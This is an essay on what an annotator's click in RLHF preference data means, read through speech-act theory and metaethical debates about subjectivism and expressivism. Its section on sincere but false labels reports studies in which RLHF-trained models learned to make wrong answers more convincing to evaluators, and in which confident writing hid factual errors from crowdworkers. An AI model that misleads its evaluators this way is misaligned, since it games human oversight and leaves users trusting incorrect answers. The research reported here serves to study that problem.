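# What a Human Preference Label Means: Report, Expression or Prediction

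## How preference labels are made and what they might say

A preference label is a person's recorded answer to a question asking them to choose between two or more responses from an AI system. AI companies collect these labels in large numbers and use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people who answer are called annotators, and most are paid. The technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good response without being able to define one. For example, nobody has written a formula for whether a condolence letter has the right tone, but most readers can pick the better of two.

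It is less clear what the annotator means by choosing a response. The annotator might be stating a belief, expressing approval, predicting what other people would choose, or deciding how the system should behave. The usual training method treats all of these the same way.

### From the question to the trained model

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. Response A is short and blunt. It says the letter isn't ready because the second paragraph repeats the first and the employer's name has a typo. Response B points out the same two faults but is longer and gentler, and begins with praise. Suppose also that 60% of people like A more and 40% like B more.

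An annotator sees the prompt (the user's message), two responses and a question, and clicks an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements and found that they re-read a response in roughly half of all trials, most often the one they went on to choose, and rarely went back to the prompt. This suggests that annotators compare the responses with each other more than they compare either with the prompt.

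The format for recording a preference varies. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale whose midpoint is a tie and the eight-point scale Anthropic used in its early work on Claude, whose even number of points rules out ties. Some products offer only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Before training, developers mostly discard the finer detail and keep only which response the annotator chose and which they rejected. Lambert points out that "chosen" is a relative term, so the chosen response may also be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

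Annotators answer the question under written instructions, often long ones, which the company buying the labels works out with the firm that supplies the annotators. Outsiders seldom see these instructions. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, cites OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as one of the first public examples, but OpenAI later deleted them. As of 2026, by Lambert's account, no open model came with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it. So for most of the labels that shape commercial systems, the public does not know exactly what the annotators were answering. Academic studies disclose more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, asked participants to pick the answer they "would prefer to receive", on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

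The labels then go into a reward model, a second model that learns to give any response a score. Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r(A)−r(B))))

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks A. On the right side, r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two responses to this prompt, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A is two points ahead, it is about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible under the formula. Suppose a hundred annotators judge the two replies about the cover letter, each clicks the one they like more,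 and sixty click A. The gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

In the last step, the language model, called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A policy that learns from many comparisons like this one will drift towards short, blunt replies. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) adds a step between the click and the reward model. When several annotators have judged the same responses, someone has to decide how to combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. Coyne also notes that some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the labels.

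The formula includes the prompt and each response, but not the question the labeler was asked. A click on A enters the calculation in the same form whether the question was "Which is more helpful?" or "Which do you prefer?", even though what the scores estimate depends on what the clicks meant.

### Why a click can say something

In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do much with language besides describing the world, such as promising, appointing, apologising and betting. These acts are usually called speech acts, and Austin's student John Searle developed a systematic theory of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a speech act as one that a person can perform by meaning that they are doing so. Promising is a speech act by this definition, but convincing is not, because a speaker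 can't convince a listener just by meaning to.

The definition does not mention words, and some speech acts don't need them. EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin* includes one of Austin's examples, a gambler who bets by putting a coin into a slot machine. Searle compared performing a speech act by uttering words to voting by marking an X on a ballot paper. Like that X, a preference label is a small mark that gets its meaning from its setting.

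Philosophers distinguish the content of a speech act from its force. The content of "You'll be more punctual in the future" is that the listener will be more punctual, and its force may be that of a prediction, a command or a threat. An annotator's click has content only as an answer to a question. On one standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the content of a question is the set of its complete answers. For "Which is better?", asked about two responses, the answers are that A is better and that B is better, plus a tie if the screen allows one. The annotator picks one of these by clicking and puts it forward as their answer.

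Annotators say something by clicking, because somebody has asked them a question and they click so that the asker will take the click as an answer. Sorting alone does not require a speech act. Searle observes in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* that a person can classify objects silently, by throwing the A's into one box and the B's into another. The case for treating a choice as a statement is weaker when nobody asks. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures, and the companies train on which one the user selects, but the user may simply want the picture and not be telling anyone anything.

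In *Please Like This Paper*, McDonald concludes that a "like" on social media has no stable content and works more like a nod. McDonald doubts that a like amounts to the statement "I like this", partly because people do not dispute whether likes are truthful, and rejects the idea that it amounts to a cheer, because people like posts about bereavements without feeling anything positive. A preference label differs from a like because it answers a question, so it has a content even when its force remains open.

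A click can also do more than one thing. *Online Communication*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that liking a Facebook post may express agreement and, either way, pushes the post up the ranking. An annotator's click likewise helps to train a model, whatever else the annotator means by it and whether or not they are thinking about training.

### One click after four questions

Suppose an annotator called Dana is among the 40% who prefer the gentler response B, but knows that most people prefer A. Dana clicks A.

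If the question was "Which do you prefer?", the click means that Dana prefers A, which is false. If it was "Which would most users prefer?", the click means that most users would prefer A. That is true, at least if users resemble people in general, and it doesn't depend on Dana's own taste. If it was "Which is more helpful?", the click means that A would help the user more. Whether it would depends on the user, and neither Dana's preference nor the majority's settles it. A confident applicant with ten minutes to spare may do better with the blunt reply, while a discouraged one may read it, close the window and send nothing.

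"Which is better?" is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it does not specify better at what, or for whom. By clicking A, Dana might be judging its quality by a standard Dana has in mind, expressing approval of it, reporting a preference for it, or ruling that the system should answer this way. Coyne calls such wording thin, meaning that it fits several accounts of the annotator's job, and finds the problem even in longer instructions. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that an annotator who read that would not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words.

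Other wordings favor one reading more strongly. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?", which asks the annotator to answer on the company's behalf, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?", which comes close to asking for a ruling. The phrase "would prefer to receive" is harder to classify because it asks annotators what they would want as the person getting the reply, and most of them did not write the cover letter.

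### Five readings and the ways they fail

Austin studied speech acts by looking at how they go wrong. He distinguished misfires, where the attempted act is not performed, from abuses, where it is performed insincerely. Statements can also fail by being false. These kinds of failure are enough to distinguish the things a preference label might be.

A *belief report* states what the annotator takes to be true, for example that A is more helpful. It typically fails by being false. Dana may sincerely believe that the blunt reply would help the applicant, but the applicant may give up on the letter after reading it. Annotators also commit to their belief reports to different degrees. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry distinguishes asserting, conjecturing and guessing. Someone who asserts something must be ready to answer "How do you know?", someone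 who conjectures must have at least some reason to offer, and someone who guesses needs none. A bare click looks the same in all three cases. A graded scale does not solve this problem, because "slightly better" may mean a small difference or an uncertain judgment.

A *self-report* is a belief report about the annotator's own attitude, such as "I prefer A". It can also be false, even when the annotator is sincere. Dana might report preferring A because they think of themselves as someone who values directness, yet feel relieved whenever a reply like B appears.

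An *expression of approval* voices an attitude without stating that anyone has it. Like a cheer, it can be insincere but not false. An annotator who finds both replies tedious and clicks A to reach the next item has expressed approval insincerely, but has made no factual mistake. This sense of "express" is narrower than Searle's, in which nearly every speech act expresses some state of mind and a plain assertion expresses a belief.

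Two positions in the philosophy of ethics disagree about whether evaluative sentences report attitudes or express them. Subjectivism holds that they state facts about someone's attitudes. On this view, "A is better" means something like "I approve of A", or "people like me approve of A", and is true if the approval exists. Expressivism holds that evaluative sentences express attitudes and don't describe facts, even facts about attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* entry gives the example of a person who can show dislike by saying "I dislike this" or by booing. Both convey the dislike, but only the statement could be false. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of expressivism, argued that expressing an attitude is different from reporting it. Applied to preference labels, subjectivism treats the click as a self-report, while expressivism treats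 it as an expression of approval.

A *prediction of others' judgments* is a claim about what some other person or group would choose. It is wrong when the annotator is mistaken about them. In the cover-letter case, an annotator who loves A and clicks it believing that most people share that taste has predicted correctly, but would have been wrong if the majority had gone the other way. Searle limits predictions to statements about the future, but here the term also covers what people would choose if asked.

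A *decision* is a label that the annotator gives in order to settle or teach how the system should behave. Austin contrasted "a decision that something is to be so" with a judgment that it already is, and Searle explains the contrast with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the checkout the two lists are identical. If the detective had written "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, the detective would correct his list. If the shopper's own list said "bacon", crossing it out would not correct his mistake. Belief reports, self-reports and predictions are like the detective's list, because they have to match something that is already the case or would be. A decision is like the shopper's list. If annotators have decided for blunt replies and the system keeps producing gentle, lengthy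 ones, the system needs correcting. A cheer does not have to match anything, and the system does not have to match the cheer.

A decision can be unwise, but its characteristic failure is that the person making it lacks the authority to do so. If someone with no authority over a liner declares a new name for it, the liner keeps its old name. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has authority over an AI system merely by being an annotator, but argues that annotators could acquire some if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the system's designers agreed to be bound by them. Unlike the failed renaming, an annotator's click takes effect even without authority, because it still enters the training data and raises r(A).

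## The label as a report of belief

The simplest account of a preference label is that a sincere annotator believes the answer they click. We naturally assume the same of a colleague who says "the first one" when asked which of two summaries is more accurate.

The belief may be about the responses or about the annotator. Suppose response B had told the applicant that the employer's name was correct. If the question is "Which is more accurate?", an annotator who clicks A states a belief about the responses, which anyone can check by looking up the employer. If the question is "Which do you prefer?", the annotator who clicks A reports their own preference, and looking up the employer can't show that report to be wrong. Someone else may know better than the annotator which response is accurate, but will seldom know better which one the annotator prefers, even if annotators don't know their own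 preferences perfectly.

### How annotation projects check their labels

If annotators use labels to report beliefs about the responses, some labels are mistaken, and it makes sense to choose qualified annotators, test them and sometimes overrule them. Many projects do this, which is the strongest sign that developers treat labels as "evidence" in Coyne's sense.

An early example is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained in 2022. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They asked annotators whether a conversation broke a given rule, and separately asked which of several replies was best. Annotators first completed a tutorial and comprehension checks. An annotator can be wrong about whether a reply offers financial advice, and precise rules helped annotators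 agree. In a test on 1,078 conversations, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.53 for specific rules about harm and 0.37 for one general rule against harmful statements.

Glaese and colleagues also examined cases where annotators had said Sparrow should cite evidence from the web but Sparrow had cited none. In about half of these cases, the annotators changed their minds after seeing the reply. The researchers attributed some of the remaining cases to "simple mislabelling by the raters", a description that makes sense only if a label can be wrong.

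Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers, people who take small jobs through online marketplaces. The researchers told them to choose the more helpful and honest response, but mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, again using their own understanding of the word. The researchers selected people who wrote well because they expected them to judge responses better too. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They also said that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. When the researchers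 later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs, they found what they called poor agreement, about 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

These hopes assume that labels state beliefs about the responses. A crowd can be wise, and some people can be better judges than others, only if the question has an answer, as the weight of an ox does. The members of the crowd must also be answering the same question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean thorough and another takes it to mean quick to read, averaging their labels does not reveal how helpful a response is.

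More recent projects require more checking from annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the data behind a family of open reward models. Annotators had to use a search engine for comparisons that involved fact-checking and get an AI model to run the code for those that involved programming. If an annotator could not tell which response was better, the team discarded the pair.

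Fact-checking labels on single claims, rather than comparisons, are treated even more like reports. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators judged each claim and recorded the web address and passage that supported their verdict. When they disagreed, a verdict that the evidence supported or refuted the claim took precedence over a verdict that there wasn't enough information. One annotator who has found the right page can therefore outweigh two who haven't, which is sensible if labels report what annotators found but would be strange if they were votes. Two more annotators later relabelled 50 of the claims from the same passages, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them.

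### Labels that are sincere and false

Two older experiments caught annotators giving labels of this kind. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to check Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully marked 300 responses themselves, to estimate the true error rate. These are the results once they had set aside responses in which the model refused to answer:

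| Instruction to the model | Responses in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the writing became more assertive, crowdworkers found fewer errors and the researchers found more. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, but bias could explain the whole gap only if they had marked nonexistent errors in more than a fifth of the authoritative responses.

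Another result from Hosking and colleagues suggests how annotators come to miss errors. They sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant doesn't make a response's facts less accurate, but crowdworkers marked these responses as containing more factual errors. The researchers suspect that annotators form an overall impression first, which then influences how they judge the details. If so, even a belief about accuracy can partly reflect how much the annotator likes the response.

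Hosking and colleagues also had a separate group rate each response from 1 to 5 by how happy they would personally be to receive it, which is closer to a self-report. Factual errors lowered these ratings far less than refusals to answer did. Someone who would be happy with a confident answer that gets a date wrong is right to say so, though they may stop being happy with it once someone points out the error.

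In the other experiment, annotators earned more for being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared annotators' verdicts on models' work from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five hired annotators judged a model's answers to questions about a long passage. They could read the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Ten students judged computer programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each.

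Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. The students accepted 29.6% of the models' wrong programs before training and 47.9% after it. On the reading questions, annotators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it when the reward model was built for that task. Those figures were 46.7% and 70.2% when the reward model was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and say which answer is better. Carelessness does not explain the change, because annotators used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students wrote slightly more tests for the programs produced after it.

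The models in both experiments are now outdated. Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. The annotators also judged outputs one at a time instead of comparing them. The Chatbot Arena result is still relevant to comparisons, because a model trained to win them got better at passing off wrong answers as correct. If users of the site clicked to state which answer they believed was correct, some of those beliefs were probably false, but if they clicked to state which answer they preferred, their statements may all have been true.

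Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, took 100 pairs of long factual answers and planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one answer of each pair. Three annotators then compared the answers. They called a tie 18% of the time, and when they chose, they picked the answer without planted errors about 77% of the time. More than a third of their labels therefore failed to identify the more accurate answer. Some annotators may have noticed an error and still preferred that answer, in which case the label would be a true report of their preference rather than a sign of a false belief about accuracy.

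An AI judge based on GPT-4o, with simple instructions, picked the right answer 63% of the time, and 81% of the time when it could check claims on the web. If a label states a belief about accuracy, its value depends on what the judge knows, so it is reasonable to replace the annotator with a better-informed judge. This reasoning does not apply if the label is a self-report, because a search engine cannot replace the person reporting.

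### What a belief about tone could be about

The belief reading fits questions of accuracy well but is harder to apply to tone. An annotator may sincerely think that the blunt reply to the applicant has the better tone, but it isn't obvious what fact would make this belief true or false.

A realist about tone holds that there are facts about tone that do not depend on what the annotator likes. Some of these facts concern the effect on the reader. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied replies to people who had shared a personal problem. One of their questions was how far the reply would make that person "feel understood", which the annotator's own taste does not settle.

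Other facts about tone depend on local convention. A greeting that is friendly in one country may be rude in another, and people who live there can tell. *JuICE* (2026) recruited 44 native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, each of whom had spent at least half their life in that country. They marked cultural and linguistic errors in AI responses and graded how serious each one was, and other annotators checked the marks. This method treats cultural fit as a fact that locals can know, even if outsiders get it wrong.

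Kumar and colleagues' results partly support the realist. Experts in their study agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did, as one would expect if there were facts that experts were better at detecting. But the experts' agreement varied by question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their median was 0.76 for whether a reply tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings, and only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of them. An attempt to explore someone's feelings usually appears in the text as a question, whereas annotators have to infer understanding. A realist can answer that some facts are harder to detect. However, experts may agree because they had similar training, and their agreement does not prove how the person with the problem would have felt.

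In other comparisons, the realist has less basis for saying that one response is better. Liu and colleagues found conversations in which the user asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification, differing only in phrasing. They concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". A realist could call these pairs ties, but then an annotator who has to pick a winner can only guess or say something false.

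Yet labels on subjective questions are far from random. When people relabeled Liu and colleagues' checked pairs without help from AI, the new labels matched the old ones on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. A realist might take the small difference as a sign that subjective questions have answers too, but shared taste or shared guidelines would explain it equally well.

Subjectivists reply that annotators can always report their own attitude, such as liking A's tone more. On this view, every such label is true or false, but much of the checking is pointless. A bereavement counsellor may know how grieving people react to a letter, but has no special knowledge of which letter Dana likes. The view also fits badly with the reasons people give. If asked why the blunt reply was better, Dana would probably describe the reply rather than a personal attitude towards it.

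A subjectivist can meet part of this objection by saying that "better" means what the annotator would like if they knew the relevant facts. Someone who rates an answer highly without noticing the wrong date may then be mistaken, because they might not like the answer if they knew about the error, so fact-checking has a purpose again. But two annotators who knew all the facts could still give opposite labels and both be right if their tastes differed.

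### What disagreement means

Suppose Dana clicks A and another annotator, Sam, clicks B. If the question was "Which is more accurate?", they contradict each other. At least one of them is wrong, and it makes sense to check the facts to find out who. If the question was "Which do you prefer?", both answers can be true, so there is no factual dispute to resolve.

The same agreement figure can mean different things depending on what the labels report. The researchers and crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study disagreed on about 37% of the pairs they compared. If the labels state beliefs about which response is more helpful, in one fixed sense of the word, then at least one group was wrong about each of those pairs. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least 37%, so at least one group was wrong 18.5% of the time or more. If the labels are self-reports, the figure shows only that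 the two groups often liked different responses, and perhaps nobody made a mistake. Because the crowdworkers could interpret "helpful" for themselves, some of the people who disagreed may have been answering different questions.

A majority vote also does something different in each case. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that majorities can be more reliable than individuals. If annotators judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time, and a majority of five about 84%. But if each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is less reliable than an individual. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, annotators rejected only about 35% of the wrong answers after the model's training. If each annotator had that chance of rejecting any wrong answer, independently of the others, a majority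 of three would reject only about 28%. Real annotators are also not fully independent. If confident writing misleads most of them in the same direction, adding annotators helps less than Condorcet's calculation suggests.

When a label reports an annotator's own preference, disagreeing with the majority doesn't make it wrong. If 60 of 100 annotators sincerely prefer the blunt reply, the other 40 are not mistaken, and a developer who removes their labels as noise discards true statements. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) takes a similar view of experts who give conflicting answers to subjective questions, treating their disagreement as part of what researchers should try to understand and not just as bad data.

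But treating labels as self-reports makes some disagreements disappear too easily. If Dana and Sam argue about whether the blunt reply is better, they think they disagree about something. If Sam then says they are both right because each was only describing themselves, Dana is unlikely to be satisfied.

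## The label as an expression of approval

If Dana and Sam were each describing themselves, they would have nothing to argue about, and it is hard to find a fact about tone that would settle their argument. Expressivists say instead that someone who calls the blunt reply better is voicing approval of it. On this view, an annotator who clicks A in answer to "Which is better?" is also expressing approval of A.

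### Ayer on boredom and theft

Ayer gave the classic statement of this view in chapter 6 of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that if you tell someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money", you state only that they stole the money. The word "wrongly" shows how you feel, as a tone of horror or a row of exclamation marks would, and adds nothing that could be true or false. Ayer treated aesthetic words such as "beautiful" and "hideous" in the same way, and these are closer than moral words to what annotators judge when they compare the tone of two replies.

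Ayer used the example of boredom to separate this view from subjectivism. A person can express boredom by saying "I am bored", or through their tone of voice while talking about something else. Subjectivists treat "A is better" like the sentence "I am bored", while Ayer treated it like the bored tone of voice.

Ayer argued against subjectivism by pointing out that people can admit to sometimes approving of bad things without contradicting themselves. Similarly, an annotator who enjoys bluntness but thinks this applicant needs encouragement can sensibly say, "I prefer A, but B is better." If "better" meant "preferred by me", the remark would be a contradiction.

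Ayer could also explain why Dana, when asked for reasons, describes the reply rather than a personal attitude. Ayer thought that when people seem to argue about value, they are arguing about facts, hoping that agreement on the facts will lead the other person to feel as they do. Dana might point out that A gets to the typo sooner, hoping that Sam will then prefer A too. If Sam accepts every such point and still favors B, then on Ayer's view they have nothing left to argue about. Ayer thought that people resort to abuse at this stage.

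### Disagreement in attitude

Ayer accepted that, on this view, a person who calls thrift a virtue and a person who calls it a vice do not contradict each other. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson also held that evaluative words express attitudes, but thought the two people really disagree.

*The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (Stevenson, 1937) begins with a question much like the one annotators answer: "Is this alternative better than that?" Stevenson set three conditions for any account of "good". People must be able to disagree sensibly about what is good, anyone who recognizes a thing as good must become more inclined to favor it, and science alone must not be able to settle what is good. "Desired by me" fails the first condition, because one speaker's "I desire this" is compatible with another's "I don't". "Approved by most people" fails the second, because a person can see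 that the majority approves of something without being drawn to it. It also fails the third, because a vote could then prove that something is good. Stevenson thought that people who accept a vote as final proof have built their democratic ideals into their definition of "good". Developers who let a majority of annotators decide which response is better make a similar choice, which may be a good one but does not follow from what "better" means.

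Stevenson called the remaining kind of conflict "disagreement in attitude." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* retells an example about two people who want to dine together. One wants a restaurant with music and the other a quiet one. They may agree on every fact about both restaurants and still disagree about where to eat until they want to go to the same place.

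The two disagree because they want to dine together. If they were eating separately, they would merely have different tastes. Likewise, if Dana wants to receive replies like A and Sam wants to receive replies like B, a chatbot that adapts to each user could satisfy both. But if each wants the chatbot to answer everyone in their own favorite way, at most one can get what they want. The label does not record whether the annotator wants a kind of reply only for themselves or for everyone.

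Stevenson also thought that people use evaluative words mainly to influence each other's attitudes, and he compared the difference between influencing attitudes and describing them to the difference between irrigating a desert and describing it. This part of the theory fits annotators less well. Dana and Sam usually work alone and never see each other's clicks, so neither can use them to influence the other's attitudes. The clicks do influence the model, but an annotator who clicks for that purpose is closer to making a decision than to voicing approval.

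### What a click would express

Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn gave expressivism its modern form by replacing Ayer's bursts of feeling with more considered attitudes. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard said this attitude is the acceptance of norms, so someone who says "A is better" expresses their acceptance of standards that favor A. Blackburn describes evaluative talk as avowing a "practical state" in order to coordinate with other people, and stresses that people try to improve their attitudes by reflection.

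Gibbard also explained what it is to express a state of mind, using an example that Schroeder (2008) discusses at length in *Expression for Expressivists*. Caesar tells Cleopatra that pirates captured him in his youth. Cleopatra thinks he is sincere, so she infers that he believes it. She also thinks he knows about his own youth, so she infers that it is true. When an annotator clicks A in answer to "Which is better?", an expressivist would have the company make only the first kind of inference and conclude that the annotator approves of A. On this reading the label has no truth conditions of its own, meaning that no state of affairs would make it true or false. But it can still be evidence of the annotator's approval, as a wince is evidence of pain.

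A preference label is only partly like a wince. Winces are mostly involuntary, whereas the company relies on the annotator's sincerity, just as Cleopatra relies on Caesar's. People also think before they make value judgments, which Jackson and Pettit (1998) point out in *A problem for expressivism* as an objection to comparing moral judgments to winces. The mouse-tracking study by De Langis and colleagues suggests that annotators think first too, since they often re-read a response. But even a considered click may have no attitude behind it, since experiments on choice blindness have found people defending choices they never made.

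The approval also has to be something other than liking. In *Does Expressivism Have Subjectivist Consequences?*, Schroeder (2010) points out that expressivists must find "Stealing is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" as strange as "Grass is green, but I don't believe it is". Neither sentence is a contradiction, but nobody could sincerely say either. If "better" expressed liking, "B is better, but I like A more" would be just as strange, and it isn't. Gibbard's version avoids this problem, because a person can accept standards that favor B and still enjoy A. On that version, a label that answers "Which is better?" is evidence of the annotator's standards, and only indirectly of what they enjoy.

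### The argument from Locke

One well-known objection is that expressivism collapses into subjectivism. Jackson and Pettit base it on the philosopher John Locke's remark that people can't use a word as a sign of something they don't know. The argument can be applied to the word "better".

1. It is arbitrary which words people use for which things. "Square" means what it does because speakers have, in effect, agreed to use it that way.
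2. People can't agree to use a word for something they can't recognise. If someone asks you to call a certain shape "Fred" but won't let you see the shape, you can't enter the agreement.
3. So if "better" is a word for voicing approval, speakers must be able to recognise approval in themselves, and they use the word sincerely only when they believe they have it.
4. If people have agreed to use a sentence when they believe that something is so, the sentence reports that it is so.
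5. "A is better" is then true if the speaker approves of A and false if not, which is what subjectivists say.

Jackson and Pettit grant that cheers such as "Hurrah" have no truth conditions, but only because the convention linking the cheer to the feeling is so loose. They compare cheers to the word "but", which suggests a contrast between two statements, though neither statement is false if there is no contrast. If the convention for "better" were that loose, they argue, expressivists could not say precisely which attitudes the word expresses.

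Annotators work from written instructions, so the conventions behind a preference label are fairly explicit. *Locke, expressivism, conditionals* (Jackson and Pettit, 2003), a later reply to critics, gives an example that is close to a click. A witness at a police line-up agrees to nod in front of the person they believe attacked them. After agreeing to this, the witness can't sensibly ask what the nod is for, because it picks out the attacker. Similarly, if annotators agree to click the response they prefer, their clicks report preferences. But if they agree to click the better response, they have agreed to click the one they judge better, which leaves open the original question of what that judgment consists in.

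The critics, Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar, distinguished agreeing when to use a word from agreeing what it is for. On their account, people agreed to use "square" for being square, but agreed only to use "good" when they approve of something. That agreement does not make "good" a word for approval. Their test case was "If it rains, the match will be cancelled". On one influential view, people use this sentence when they think cancellation is very likely given rain, and it doesn't follow that the sentence is true or false. Jackson and Pettit answered that agreeing to use words when you believe something and want to communicate it does settle what the words are for. This argument doesn't apply to the sentence about rain, they said, because being confident of cancellation given rain is not the same as believing any one proposition. They argued that it does apply to "A is better", because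 speakers have beliefs about their own approval.

Schroeder's reply seems stronger. Speakers should say "Grass is green" only when they believe it, but the sentence is about grass and could be true whatever they believed. So the conditions for using a sentence correctly can differ from the conditions for its truth, and a rule to say "A is better" only when you approve of A does not make the sentence about you. Labels about accuracy work the same way. Annotators asked "Which is more accurate?" click A when they believe A is more accurate, but they are making a claim about A.

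Schroeder acknowledges that expressivists who reply in this way have to say that all sentences, including "Grass is green", get their meaning from the states of mind they express, which is a controversial theory of language. They also have to explain sentences that use "better" without expressing approval, such as "If A is better, the applicant should read it first". Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem. Gibbard and Blackburn answer that "better" contributes to the state of mind that the whole sentence expresses, but Schroeder doubts that anyone can develop this answer well enough to explain why ordinary inferences are valid. The problem still arises for a click, even though a click cannot appear inside an "if", because the click gets its content from the question "Which is better?", and a person can ask that without approving of either response.

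### "Better" and "I prefer"

"I prefer A" identifies an attitude and the person who holds it, while "A is better" does neither. If Dana says "I prefer A" and Sam answers "That's false", Sam is accusing Dana of misdescribing their own attitude. When Sam gives the same answer to "A is better", Sam is talking about A. Jackson and Pettit are right that subjectivists can follow Stevenson and say that Dana and Sam disagree in attitude. But as Schroeder replies, subjectivists must still let Sam say that Dana spoke truly and that A isn't better, which would be an odd thing to say.

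Another test uses reported speech. *Moral Subjectivism*, a 2003 post on the blog Crooked Timber, applies this test to the word "wrong", and it also applies to "better". Sam can report Dana's remark by saying "Dana said that A is better". If "better" meant "preferred by me", Sam would be claiming that Dana had said something about Sam's preferences.

Schroeder also considers what would follow if the speaker's attitude changed. "If I didn't prefer A, I wouldn't prefer A" is trivially true, but few people would accept "If I didn't prefer A, A wouldn't be better". All of these results count against subjectivism, but they don't show that expressivism is right, because someone who believes in facts about quality can explain them as easily as an expressivist can.

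People can also express a preference by reporting it. Jackson and Pettit say that if someone says they dislike George, it would be absurd to tell them they have failed to express their dislike because they reported it. So an annotator who clicks A in answer to "Which do you prefer?" may well be expressing a preference. But they are also reporting that they have it, and the report is false if they don't. The expressivist reading therefore suits "Which is better?" more naturally than "Which do you prefer?". Experiments that vary the question could test whether annotators respond to the difference.

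### When expressivists call a label true

An expressivist needs to explain how Sam can say "That's false" about a remark that has no truth conditions. The usual explanation is minimalism about truth, the theory that "It is true that A is better" means no more than "A is better". On this theory, "true" is useful mainly because it lets people endorse a remark without repeating it or even knowing what it was, as in "What Dana said is true". Someone who approves of A can then call "A is better" true without supposing that it corresponds to any fact about quality. Expressivists can treat "belief" similarly, so that believing A is better is just being in the state of mind that people express by saying "A is better".

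In 2004 the philosopher James Dreier called the resulting difficulty "creeping minimalism". As expressivists adopt more of the vocabulary of people who believe in evaluative facts, it becomes harder to say what the two sides still disagree about.

This weakens some of the evidence about labels. When annotators call an earlier answer mistaken, or researchers write of mislabelling, they seem to treat labels as reports of belief. When the label concerns accuracy, they surely do. But an expressivist who accepts minimalism can use the same words when discussing which response is better. Jackson and Pettit also accept that being able to put "it is true that" in front of a sentence does not show that it has truth conditions. So a developer who listened to annotators discuss their choices could not tell from words such as "true", "wrong" and "believe" whether they were stating beliefs or voicing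 attitudes.

Dreier's own solution, summarised in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, compares how the two sides explain what an evaluative judgment is. Realists refer to evaluative facts and properties, whereas expressivists refer to attitudes that resemble desires. This gives philosophers a way to tell the theories apart, but it doesn't help a developer much, because both theories are compatible with Dana clicking A, changing their mind after learning more about the applicant, and calling their first answer wrong.

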